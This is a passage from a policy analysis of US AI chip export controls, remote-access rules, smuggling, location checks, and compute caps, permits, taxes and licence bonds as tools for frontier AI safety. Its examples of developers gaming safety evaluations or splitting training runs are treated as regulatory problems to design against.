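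ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, estimates that China rents about 1 million H100-equivalents of compute from foreign clouds in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total compute, including what it rents, at about 2.7 million. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

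A cap, fee or auction that covers only exports to China does not stop Chinese developers from renting compute abroad. It may encourage them to, because a developer that has to pay a 25% charge at home, or wait for a licence, has more reason to rent in Malaysia. The only way to stop this is to extend the rule to the data centres they rent from.

### The November 2026 rule

The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it.

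The threshold for "significant" compute is 12 million TPP in total for customers from China and other embargoed countries, or about 760 H100s. At the training speed used earlier, that many chips would take around 17 months to complete a run of 10^25 operations, so the threshold allows ordinary business use but not quick training of a leading model. Morrison Foerster describes several provisions that make the threshold harder to avoid.

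- **Linked sites count together.** An operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing a cluster between buildings if a network joins them into one system.
- **Later changes count.** A data centre that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence before it turns them over to Chinese ones.
- **Existing services count.** Operators already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, or they face future export restrictions.

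The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Companies with American headquarters and an American parent are exempt, provided the exporter reports the sale.

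Preventing leaks therefore depends largely on tracing who owns a customer. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found Chinese owners behind two of Nvidia's customers in California. An official who checked only the address would take both for American companies.

The threshold will probably restrict training models more than running them. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so they have to be linked in what the rule counts as a single system. A company that only answers users' questions can spread the work over many separate data centres, each below the limit. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to adapt by training at home and running their models abroad.

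#### First effects

Within about two weeks, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled AI cloud business. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) reports that renting a B300 in China became nearly 10% more expensive after mid-November. In the United States, the hourly price of the same chip fell by about 7%, from $7.72 in October to $7.19 in late November. The rule would push prices in these directions, because it leads Chinese customers to rent in China and leaves data centres elsewhere with fewer customers. But the American figures start in October, before the rule, and 方 attributes the fall to plentiful supply.

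Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that thousands of B300s came onto the market and that one dealer, GPU Mart, attributed the sales to the rule. This could increase smuggling for a time, because a data centre that has lost its Chinese tenants holds chips worth several times their book value in Shenzhen, and the tenants still want them. However, resellers in Shenzhen said at the start of December that they had run out of B300s and that buyers were settling for older models.

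Larger effects may not appear until after 17 February 2027, when the 90 days run out. Nvidia had already begun to limit such rentals itself. Downing reports that the company required its cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese. Even under that limit, a partner with 100,000 chips could have rented 49,000 to Chinese customers, far more than the government's threshold allows without a licence.

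### Huawei chips and copied models

Buyers can also replace American chips with Chinese ones. Climate economists calculate the leakage rate for this sort of substitution by dividing the increase outside the rule by the reduction inside it. If Washington withholds 100,000 chips and buyers replace them with Huawei chips that can do the work of 40,000 of the withheld chips, the leakage rate is 40%.

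In the short run, the leakage rate depends more on how fast Chinese factories can expand than on demand. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun to move their 2027 hardware budgets to domestic chips, according to Reuters reporting cited by 方. If Huawei's factories are already full, most of that money will at first raise prices or lengthen waiting lists. Over several years it can pay for new factories, and then the leakage rate rises. A ban gives Chinese chipmakers the most certain market to invest in, because under a fee they would still face American competition.

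A third kind of leakage is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. That developer still needs compute, but it avoids much of the first developer's trial and error. The US government has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this with American models. No quota or charge on chip exports can prevent distillation, and a tighter one makes it more attractive because distillation saves compute, which is then scarcer. To stop it, a government would have to control who uses the models, which is up to the companies that run them.

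Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) goes further and argues that AI has outgrown controls based on hardware. It cites DeepSeek, which released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors by using memory better and training on synthetic data. But chips still matter despite these methods, since Chinese buyers are paying five times the American price for a B300 server. The argument is stronger against relying on chip controls alone, and Chatham House recommends adding checks on cloud customers and on large-scale use of finished models.

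### What each instrument requires of officials

Officials have to check different things under each rule, and so people cheat in different ways.

| Instrument | What officials have to check | Usual way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Whether any chip reaches a barred buyer | Buy in an open country and move the chips on |
| Cap | How many chips of each model leave, and where they end up | Leave shipments out of the count |
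| Flat fee | The same count, and whether each chip's fee was paid | Declare the chip as a type that owes less |
| Revenue share | The count and the true sale price | Put a low price on the invoice and collect the rest another way |
| Auctioned licences | The count and who holds each licence | Bid or buy through a front company |

A revenue share is the hardest of these instruments to check at the border. A seller could split a $30,000 sale into $20,000 for the chip and $10,000 for software or support, which would reduce a 25% payment from $7,500 to $5,000. A flat fee removes that incentive because the amount due does not depend on the price. Officials only need to identify the chip, which a laboratory can do.

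Tracking chips after sale is much more expensive than counting them at the border. The government would not need to track them if it charged everyone a fee and did not care who ended up with the chips. If it bars some users, however, it has to track the chips under every instrument. Switching from a cap to a charge therefore saves little enforcement work unless the government also stops barring users.

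Legal buyers can help with enforcement if they lose money when others cheat. A company that paid $25,000 for a licence has good reason to report a competitor that smuggles. One that received its licence free has a weaker reason, though smuggling still lowers the licence's value.

#### How large is the enforcement agency?

At a House hearing on 14 July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler called the enforcement unit at the Bureau of Industry and Security "overburdened". According to Legis1, a news service that covers Congress, the administration had asked for an extra $215 million, which would raise the bureau's budget to $450 million and pay for more than 300 new enforcement officers. The servers in the Super Micro case were worth more than five times that budget. The 25% duty on H200s may have raised between $200 million and $600 million in a single quarter. Even the low estimate would nearly cover the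 increase, but the money goes to the Treasury, not the bureau.

More officers would not solve everything. The government had added no companies to its main export blacklist for eight months, and members of both parties suspected it was holding back to protect trade talks with Beijing. Republican Bill Huizenga pressed Kessler on guidance from May that appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes. A buyer who expects to keep smuggled chips will pay more for them, which widens the smuggler's margin.

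#### Should chips report where they are?

Huizenga's Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to establish security mechanisms for exported advanced chips, including ways to verify their location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026), and it was still before Congress at the end of April.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A computer at a known place sends the chip a coded message, and the chip returns an answer that only it could produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Several computers in different places can narrow the area further.

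Supporters of location checks argue that officials cannot enforce a rule about where chips go if they cannot track them after the first sale. John Moolenaar said the bill would make it harder for China to steal from the United States. Location checks would also save inspectors' time. The argument over Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips has gone on for a year, partly because people had to visit warehouses and count boxes, whereas regular location reports would have revealed that chips were missing within days. Officials might also be willing to license more chips for Malaysia if they could see that the chips stayed there. Nvidia has already introduced a tracking system called Fleet Intelligence, which Huang said would help detect and prevent smuggling.

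The checks have technical limits. Timing cannot distinguish chips in Hong Kong from chips in neighboring Shenzhen, and it works less well where there are few trusted computers nearby. A smuggler can also disconnect the chips from the internet. Officials would then have to treat a missing response as the warning, but chips in storage or under repair don't respond either, so officials would need staff to follow up each case. The checks would mostly miss chips already in China unless a software update could reach them.

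Foreign customers may also object to hardware that reports to a company in California, particularly if they fear the same feature could switch it off. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia in 2025 about possible tracking and shutdown features in the H20. If such fears push buyers in Southeast Asia or the Gulf towards Huawei, the checks will reduce smuggling but increase substitution. A mechanism that only confirms a chip's location, and that outside experts can inspect, should worry customers less than one that can disable the chip.

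Location checks also do nothing about remote access. The chip in Johor would correctly report that it was in Malaysia while the customer in Shenzhen used it, and only the data centre's records would identify that customer.

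## Do caps or charges make AI developers safer?

A cap or a uniform charge makes compute scarcer for every developer without rewarding the careful ones. Suppose two companies each train a model on 10,000 chips, and one of them uses another 1,000 to test its model for dangerous behaviour. At a fee of $5,000 a chip, the careful company pays $55 million and the other pays $50 million. The fee may still reduce the danger by slowing both companies. But to make developers more careful, a government has to attach conditions to their compute, charge them less for safer work, or threaten to cut off their access.

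### Does expensive compute make developers more cautious?

A higher price can change how developers divide their compute even if it comes with no conditions. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled a race in which each developer buys compute and splits it between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely:

p = Bx^β

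s = Ay^α / p^θ

Here x is the compute a developer spends on performance p, y is the compute it spends on safety, and s is the odds that it causes no disaster. A and B measure how productive the compute is, and α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to more of it. If θ is above zero, safety gets harder to achieve as performance improves.

If a price rise leads a developer to cut both x and y to a fraction c of their previous levels, its safety odds change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). The odds therefore improve only if θ is greater than α/β. For example, suppose α = β = 0.5 and a developer with a 90% chance of causing no disaster, or odds of 9 to 1, halves both x and y. If θ is 2, the odds rise to 12.7 to 1 and the chance rises to 92.7%. If θ is 0.5, the chance falls to 88.3%.

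Expensive compute therefore helps only if added compute improves performance faster than it improves safety. Jensen and colleagues note that there is far less research on how compute affects safety than on how it affects performance, so nobody can say with confidence whether this condition holds. They checked their results by solving the model for many sets of values, which is weaker than a proof.

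Governments might instead give cautious developers cheaper compute. In the same model, a discount so large that rivals cannot compete makes the outcome safe, because the favoured company can win and still spend freely on safety. But a moderate discount for a company that is only somewhat more cautious than its rivals often makes a disaster more likely, because the rivals cut back on safety to keep up.

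### Risk-weighted permits

Those discounts depend on who the developer is. In February 2026 Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposed making the price depend on what the developer does. A regulator would define which training runs are high-stakes, cap the total compute for them and require tradable permits. Independent evaluations would set a multiplier for each developer:

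permits needed = compute used × multiplier

Suppose a run needs 1,000 permits before weighting, and each permit costs $50,000. If the developer has weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5, it needs 1,500 permits, which cost $75 million. If better safeguards cut the multiplier to 0.8, it needs 800 permits, which cost $40 million. The $35 million saving gives the developer a reason to spend up to that much on the better safeguards.

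The incentive weakens as the permit price falls. If the price dropped to $10,000, as can happen when regulators issue too many permits, the same safeguards would save $7 million.

Better safeguards also let developers train more. A cap of 12,000 weighted permits covers eight such runs at a multiplier of 1.5 and fifteen at 0.8. If the multipliers are accurate, each run is safer but the total risk stays about the same, so a regulator that wants the total to fall has to lower the cap as safeguards improve. If the multipliers give too much credit for safeguards, the total risk rises, because nearly twice as much training outweighs the improvement in safety.

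A multiplier for a training run is also set before anyone knows how the developer will use the model. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a related measure that multiplies a model's training compute by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the model acts and one for how widely it reaches into other systems. Officials would rescore the model whenever its reach changed. A very capable model would always score above zero for reach, even if its developer kept it isolated.

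### Doubtful evaluations, split runs and lobbying

Evaluators may not be able to set the multiplier accurately. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, called estimates of AI risk highly unreliable and warned that rules based on them may encourage developers to produce artificially low ones. They recommended that companies rely mainly on tests of what a model can do, which are easier to carry out. But Christoph's scheme is meant to give developers credit for safeguards, and a multiplier based only on capability would not do that.

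In May 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report by the developer Anthropic (METR, 2026). It found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Such an error would matter more if the result determined a charge of tens of millions of dollars.

Developers may also find it cheaper to look safe than to be safe. Suppose real safeguards cost $20 million, training a model to do well on the evaluators' tests costs $5 million, and either one earns the developer the lower multiplier. Christoph would rely on random audits and rising penalties to prevent this. If an audit has a 25% chance of exposing a developer that only trained for the tests, the penalty has to exceed $60 million before real safeguards become the cheaper choice. No penalty is large enough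 if nobody has a test that can distinguish real safeguards from this kind of training.

Christoph compares the scheme to banking rules that require more capital against riskier assets, and argues that imperfect pricing is better than none. But before the 2008 financial crisis, banks held little capital against mortgage securities that rating agencies had graded as safe, and the issuers of those securities had paid for the grades. An AI regulator could avoid that conflict of interest by choosing the evaluators itself and paying them from permit revenue.

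A developer can also try to avoid needing permits by breaking the run into pieces that each fall below the threshold. If the run costs $200 million in chips and power, and splitting it wastes 10% of the compute, the developer spends an extra $20 million but saves up to $75 million in permits. One company might train a model to just under the threshold and pass it to an affiliate, which continues the training. To prevent this, officials would have to count all the compute that went into a model, including the compute used for any earlier model it started from, and treat affiliates as one company. They would depend on the developer's records to trace that history.

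*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes, much as Heim and Koessler did, that training compute works best as a cheap first filter. It adds that developers increasingly improve results by using more compute when they run a model, which a training threshold doesn't count. Developers would try much harder to stay below a permit threshold than below a filter, because a mistake in a permit threshold could cost a developer $75 million, while a mistake in a filter means some paperwork.

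Developers that cannot avoid the permits would lobby for lower multipliers. A company whose runs need 20,000 permits a year before weighting would save $100 million a year for each 0.1 cut from its multiplier, so even expensive lobbying could be profitable. A small developer might save too little to justify an evaluation. One that needs only 50 permits would save $1.75 million by lowering its multiplier from 1.5 to 0.8. If an evaluation costs $3 million, the developer would skip it and pay the higher rate, however safe its model was.

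### Cap-and-trade for efficiency

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a scheme that looks similar but has a different purpose. They want to reduce the energy that AI uses and make it easier for academics and smaller companies to compete. Each large company would get free allowances every year for running models for customers:

A = O × B × C

O is the company's output, measured in computing operations. B is a benchmark for the energy each operation should take, and C is an adjustment that officials can make for a particular company. Suppose the benchmark is 0.9 units of energy per unit of computing, C is 1, and two companies each perform 100 units. Each company receives 90 allowances. One needs 0.75 units of energy per unit of computing, so it uses 75 allowances and sells 15. The other needs 1.2, so it has to buy 30.

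Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would do less computing under this scheme than without it. In their model, more computing reduces a model's errors, but by less and less, and each unit costs a. If k measures how quickly errors fall, a company does best with

x = (k / a)^(1/(k + 1))

units of computing. With allowances that trade at a price b per unit, it chooses

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k + 1))

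which is always less. If k is 1 and b equals a, computing falls by 29%. As with free carbon permits, the number of allowances a company receives doesn't affect its choice.

But the proof covers a single year with a fixed allocation. If officials base each year's output figure on recent use, as some carbon markets do, a company that computes more now gets more allowances later. With a benchmark of 0.9, a company of average efficiency would eventually get back 0.9 of each extra allowance it used, so the real charge would be about a tenth of the allowance price. The total number of allowances would also grow with total computing. The scheme would then limit energy per operation much more than the number of operations.

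The formula also favours efficient hardware over efficient algorithms. Bornstein and Bedi cite DeepSeek as a good example because it responded to scarce chips with methods that need fewer operations. Under their formula, a company that halved its operations in this way could sell its spare allowances at first, but its later allocations would shrink.

The scheme does little about catastrophic risk. It leaves out training, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that a cap on all development would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". A company with a dangerous but energy-efficient model would have spare allowances to sell. Officials could use C to reward safety, giving a careful company a value of 1.2 and a careless one 0.8. If each would otherwise get 1,000 allowances a year worth $50,000 apiece, the careful company would get $20 million a year more than the careless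 one. That would require reliable evaluations, as Christoph's scheme does.

### Taxes on compute and on tokens

Taxes on AI computing became a mainstream political idea in 2026, mostly because of worries about jobs. Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026) names the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang as a supporter and quotes the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson calling such a tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* divides supporters into those who want to slow job losses and those who want to replace the revenue from taxes on wages.

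Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, prefer a tax on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes and that companies already bill for. At 10%, a company that bills $1 for tokens would owe 10 cents. The cloud provider that runs the model would check the token count from outside, apply a standard rate if it could not verify the count, and inspect the system as a last resort. Governments would collect the tax where customers use the model, so countries without data centres would also get revenue. Irwin and colleagues consider a token tax as easy to audit as a tax on computing operations, but expect the token tax to harm innovation less because it applies only to final customers.

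That exemption is a weakness for safety, because a lab would pay nothing on its training runs or on the AI agents it uses for its own research. The tax might even shift compute towards these uses, since it would reduce what a chip earns from serving customers without changing the cost of using it for research. Bornstein and Bedi's scheme, which also covers only customer use, has the same weakness.

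Critics of a broader compute tax cite the standard economic result that governments should tax final goods rather than inputs. Computing is an input to work such as drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection. The economist Pascual Restrepo asked, "Why do you want to increase the cost of all of that?" Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who are more sympathetic to taxes on final AI services, compared a tax on computing resources to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Economic Forces adds that taxable computing is hard to define, that every exemption would attract lobbyists, and that data centres could move abroad.

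These are strong arguments against using a compute tax to raise revenue. They are weaker against a charge for harm, because economists generally accept that a company should pay for damage it does to others. Economic Forces accepts that principle but argues that computing may also benefit others, which would justify a subsidy.

The main difficulty with a compute tax, as with auctioned licences, is that harm varies so much between users. Suppose that out of 100 units of compute, 95 do no harm and 5 do $20,000 of expected harm each. A uniform tax set at the average harm of $1,000 per unit overcharges the 95 harmless units and charges the other 5 only a twentieth of their expected harm. The true proportions are unknown, but Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI* suggests that a general tax would fall mainly on computing outside the five best-resourced frontier developers.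 A government could tax only the largest training runs, but it would face the same problems with thresholds and split runs as Christoph's permits.

### Does scarcity squeeze safety research?

Safety research needs compute too, and it gets a small share. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The model covers a "takeoff" period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It assumes that at full speed this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. These two figures come from a scenario and are not forecasts, but the model is useful for comparing policies.

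Raising safety's share of compute to 14.8% by taking compute from customers cuts the chance of catastrophe to 58%. Making the same total sacrifice mostly at the start cuts it to about 51%, because early knowledge protects against all the later danger. Taking the extra safety compute from customers sacrifices less than taking it from capability research if customers could use at least 64% of the lab's compute once the takeoff is over. Otherwise, capability research should give some up as well. The answer also depends on how much compute a lab devotes to research. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes from those figures that capability research should give up compute.

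Gan takes the total supply of compute as given, so the model doesn't show how a lab would respond to a cap. With the lab's starting shares, if a cap removed 4% of its compute and the whole loss fell on safety, safety research would lose four-fifths of its compute. By Gan's formula, the lab's learning about safety would then slow by a little over a quarter. A cap that removed 30% could leave capability research untouched if the lab cut customers from 45% to 15% of the original total, although the lost revenue would hurt the lab.

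If the lab instead halved every use, the takeoff would last about 22 months. In Gan's main version, safety learning depends on the share of compute, not the amount, so it would continue at the same speed for four more months. In another version, where the amount matters, learning would slow by about 15% at the start. Scarcity can therefore help safety research relative to capability research, as long as the lab doesn't protect all its other uses of compute first.

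A government could try to guarantee this by exempting safety research from the cap or charge. Cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but safety research is much harder to tell from capability research. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. At $50,000 a permit, a developer that passed off a 1,000-permit capability run as safety work would save $50 million.

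Labs don't yet keep the records an inspector would need. Anthropic estimated that safety received about 6% of its research compute, but it based that figure on best-effort labels for a single week. In its filing for a share sale, the company said it plans compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

Genuine safety work that also improves capability may not be a serious problem. When Gan assumed that each unit of safety compute also did the work of 0.2 units of capability research, the chance of catastrophe under the same rule rose only from 58.1% to 58.7%. Capability research falsely labelled as safety work is worse, because it adds speed without adding safety. Capping the exemption, perhaps at 10% of a lab's compute, would limit how much of this research a lab could hide. A charge also allows a simpler approach, which is to fund safety research from the revenue. The economist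 Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should do this, and a government could then commission the research from people outside the labs.

### A licence as a bond

Developers also have a reason to behave well if they have something to lose. When a government gives away scarce licences, their holders earn quota rent every year, but only while officials keep renewing the licences. The rent then works like a bond, a sum that someone forfeits by breaking an agreement. A holder complies if

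G < qV

where G is what it would gain by breaking the conditions, q is the chance that officials catch it, and V is the value of the licences it would lose.

In the earlier example with many competing sellers, a licence for one chip was worth $25,000. Suppose a developer has 1,000 licences a year for five years. Skipping required safety tests in the first year would save it $15 million, but it would have a 20% chance of losing its licences for the other four years.

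| How the developer gets its licences | Yearly profit from them | Value at risk | Expected loss from cheating | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $25m | $100m | $20m | Yes |
| Free, with a 25% revenue share | $16.25m | $65m | $13m | No |
| Bought at auction each year | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Bought at auction for all five years, with no refund | 0 after the purchase price | $100m | $20m | Yes |

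If the developer bears the charge, the revenue share takes $8,750 of the rent on a $35,000 chip and leaves the developer the rest. A yearly auction takes all the rent in advance, so the developer loses nothing if it cannot bid next year. A fee of $25,000 a chip would have the same effect. But if the government sells five-year licences and keeps the money when it cancels one for misconduct, a developer that bought its licences has as much at stake as one that got them free.

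Free licences are an expensive way to create this incentive, because firms may waste money competing for them. Bornstein and Bedi mention an alternative, a deposit that an AI company gets back with interest if its model has caused no safety problems after a set time. A government could auction the licences, collect the revenue and still hold a $100 million deposit. Small developers might not be able to raise that much, and a developer that thinks a disaster is very unlikely would expect to get its deposit back however carelessly it worked.

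A bond works better against skipped tests and false reports than against catastrophe. The damage from a catastrophe could far exceed any deposit, and by then it would be too late to revoke the developer's licence. A large bond may also encourage a developer to hide accidents. Officials can reduce that temptation by reserving the harshest penalties for concealed problems.

The rent also has to go to the company whose conduct matters. Under the H200 rule, the exporter must vouch for how its customers screen users, so Nvidia's profit gives it a reason to choose customers carefully but gives a Chinese developer no reason to test its models. The threat to cancel a licence also has to be believable. A government that takes a share of the revenue loses money whenever it cancels one, so it may hesitate.

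Scarcity makes the threat of losing a licence stronger, because a developer that loses one cannot easily get chips elsewhere. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers that accept oversight be allowed to train potentially risky frontier models. The shortage of advanced chips would discourage secret runs. A cap could therefore improve safety indirectly, by making access valuable enough that developers accept conditions to keep it.

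### What a race changes

Competition weakens most of these incentives. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends the same scenario to three labs, each of which gains from finishing first but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the model, racing labs finish the takeoff in 18 months. The common rule that is best for them as a group would stretch it to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Gan chose the model's settings so that racing labs would take 18 months, so the useful result is the gap between the two cases, and its size depends on the assumed risk and prize.

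If every lab had to devote 25% of its compute to safety but could still race, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster.

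A permit discount may also be too small to change a developer's decision. If better safeguards delay a model by a month, and a month's lead is worth $100 million, a developer will not wait to save $35 million. The bond is weaker too if a developer expects the race to end within a year, because it then has little reason to care about its licences in year five. In the earlier example, if only one more year of licences has any value, the expected loss from cheating falls from $20 million to $5 million.

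A cap that binds every developer has an advantage because nobody who obeys it falls behind a domestic rival. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieves much less, since its rivals slow down only partly in response. A charge on American developers alone would have the same weakness if Chinese developers were close behind. But Gan's common rule limits the share of compute that goes to capability research. A cap on total compute would restrict that research less, because racing labs could protect it by cutting the compute they use to serve customers.

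Helping small companies compete could spread control of AI more widely but make the race worse. Bornstein and Bedi want to help them, arguing that it is dangerous for a few companies to control the most capable AI. In Gan's model, however, each lab has more reason to race as the number of labs grows, and total risk rises in the cases Gan calculated.

### What better algorithms change

All of these schemes have less influence over a developer when algorithms need less compute. By the upper estimate given earlier, a chip could do 8.5 times as much work after a year. The run that needed 1,000 permits would then need about 118, and better safeguards would save $4 million instead of $35 million. A developer that had been willing to spend $20 million on those safeguards no longer would be. The run might also fall below the threshold and need no permits.

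The leading developers would probably use the savings to train larger models, which would keep up the demand for permits and their price, so these developers would still have the incentive. It would weaken for followers who only wanted to reproduce last year's capabilities, and a follower with a dangerous model and weak safeguards may be as worrying as a leader.

The effect on the bond is also mixed. A developer that can manage with a few old chips loses little when officials cancel its licence, but one that needs the most capable model loses more because each chip now does more work. In Jensen and colleagues' model, an algorithm that improves performance but not safety research makes safety harder to achieve whenever θ is above zero, even if the price of compute stays the same.

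When a government rations compute to limit danger, methods like DeepSeek's are a drawback of the policy, because once a developer publishes them, anyone can use them, including developers the cap doesn't cover.
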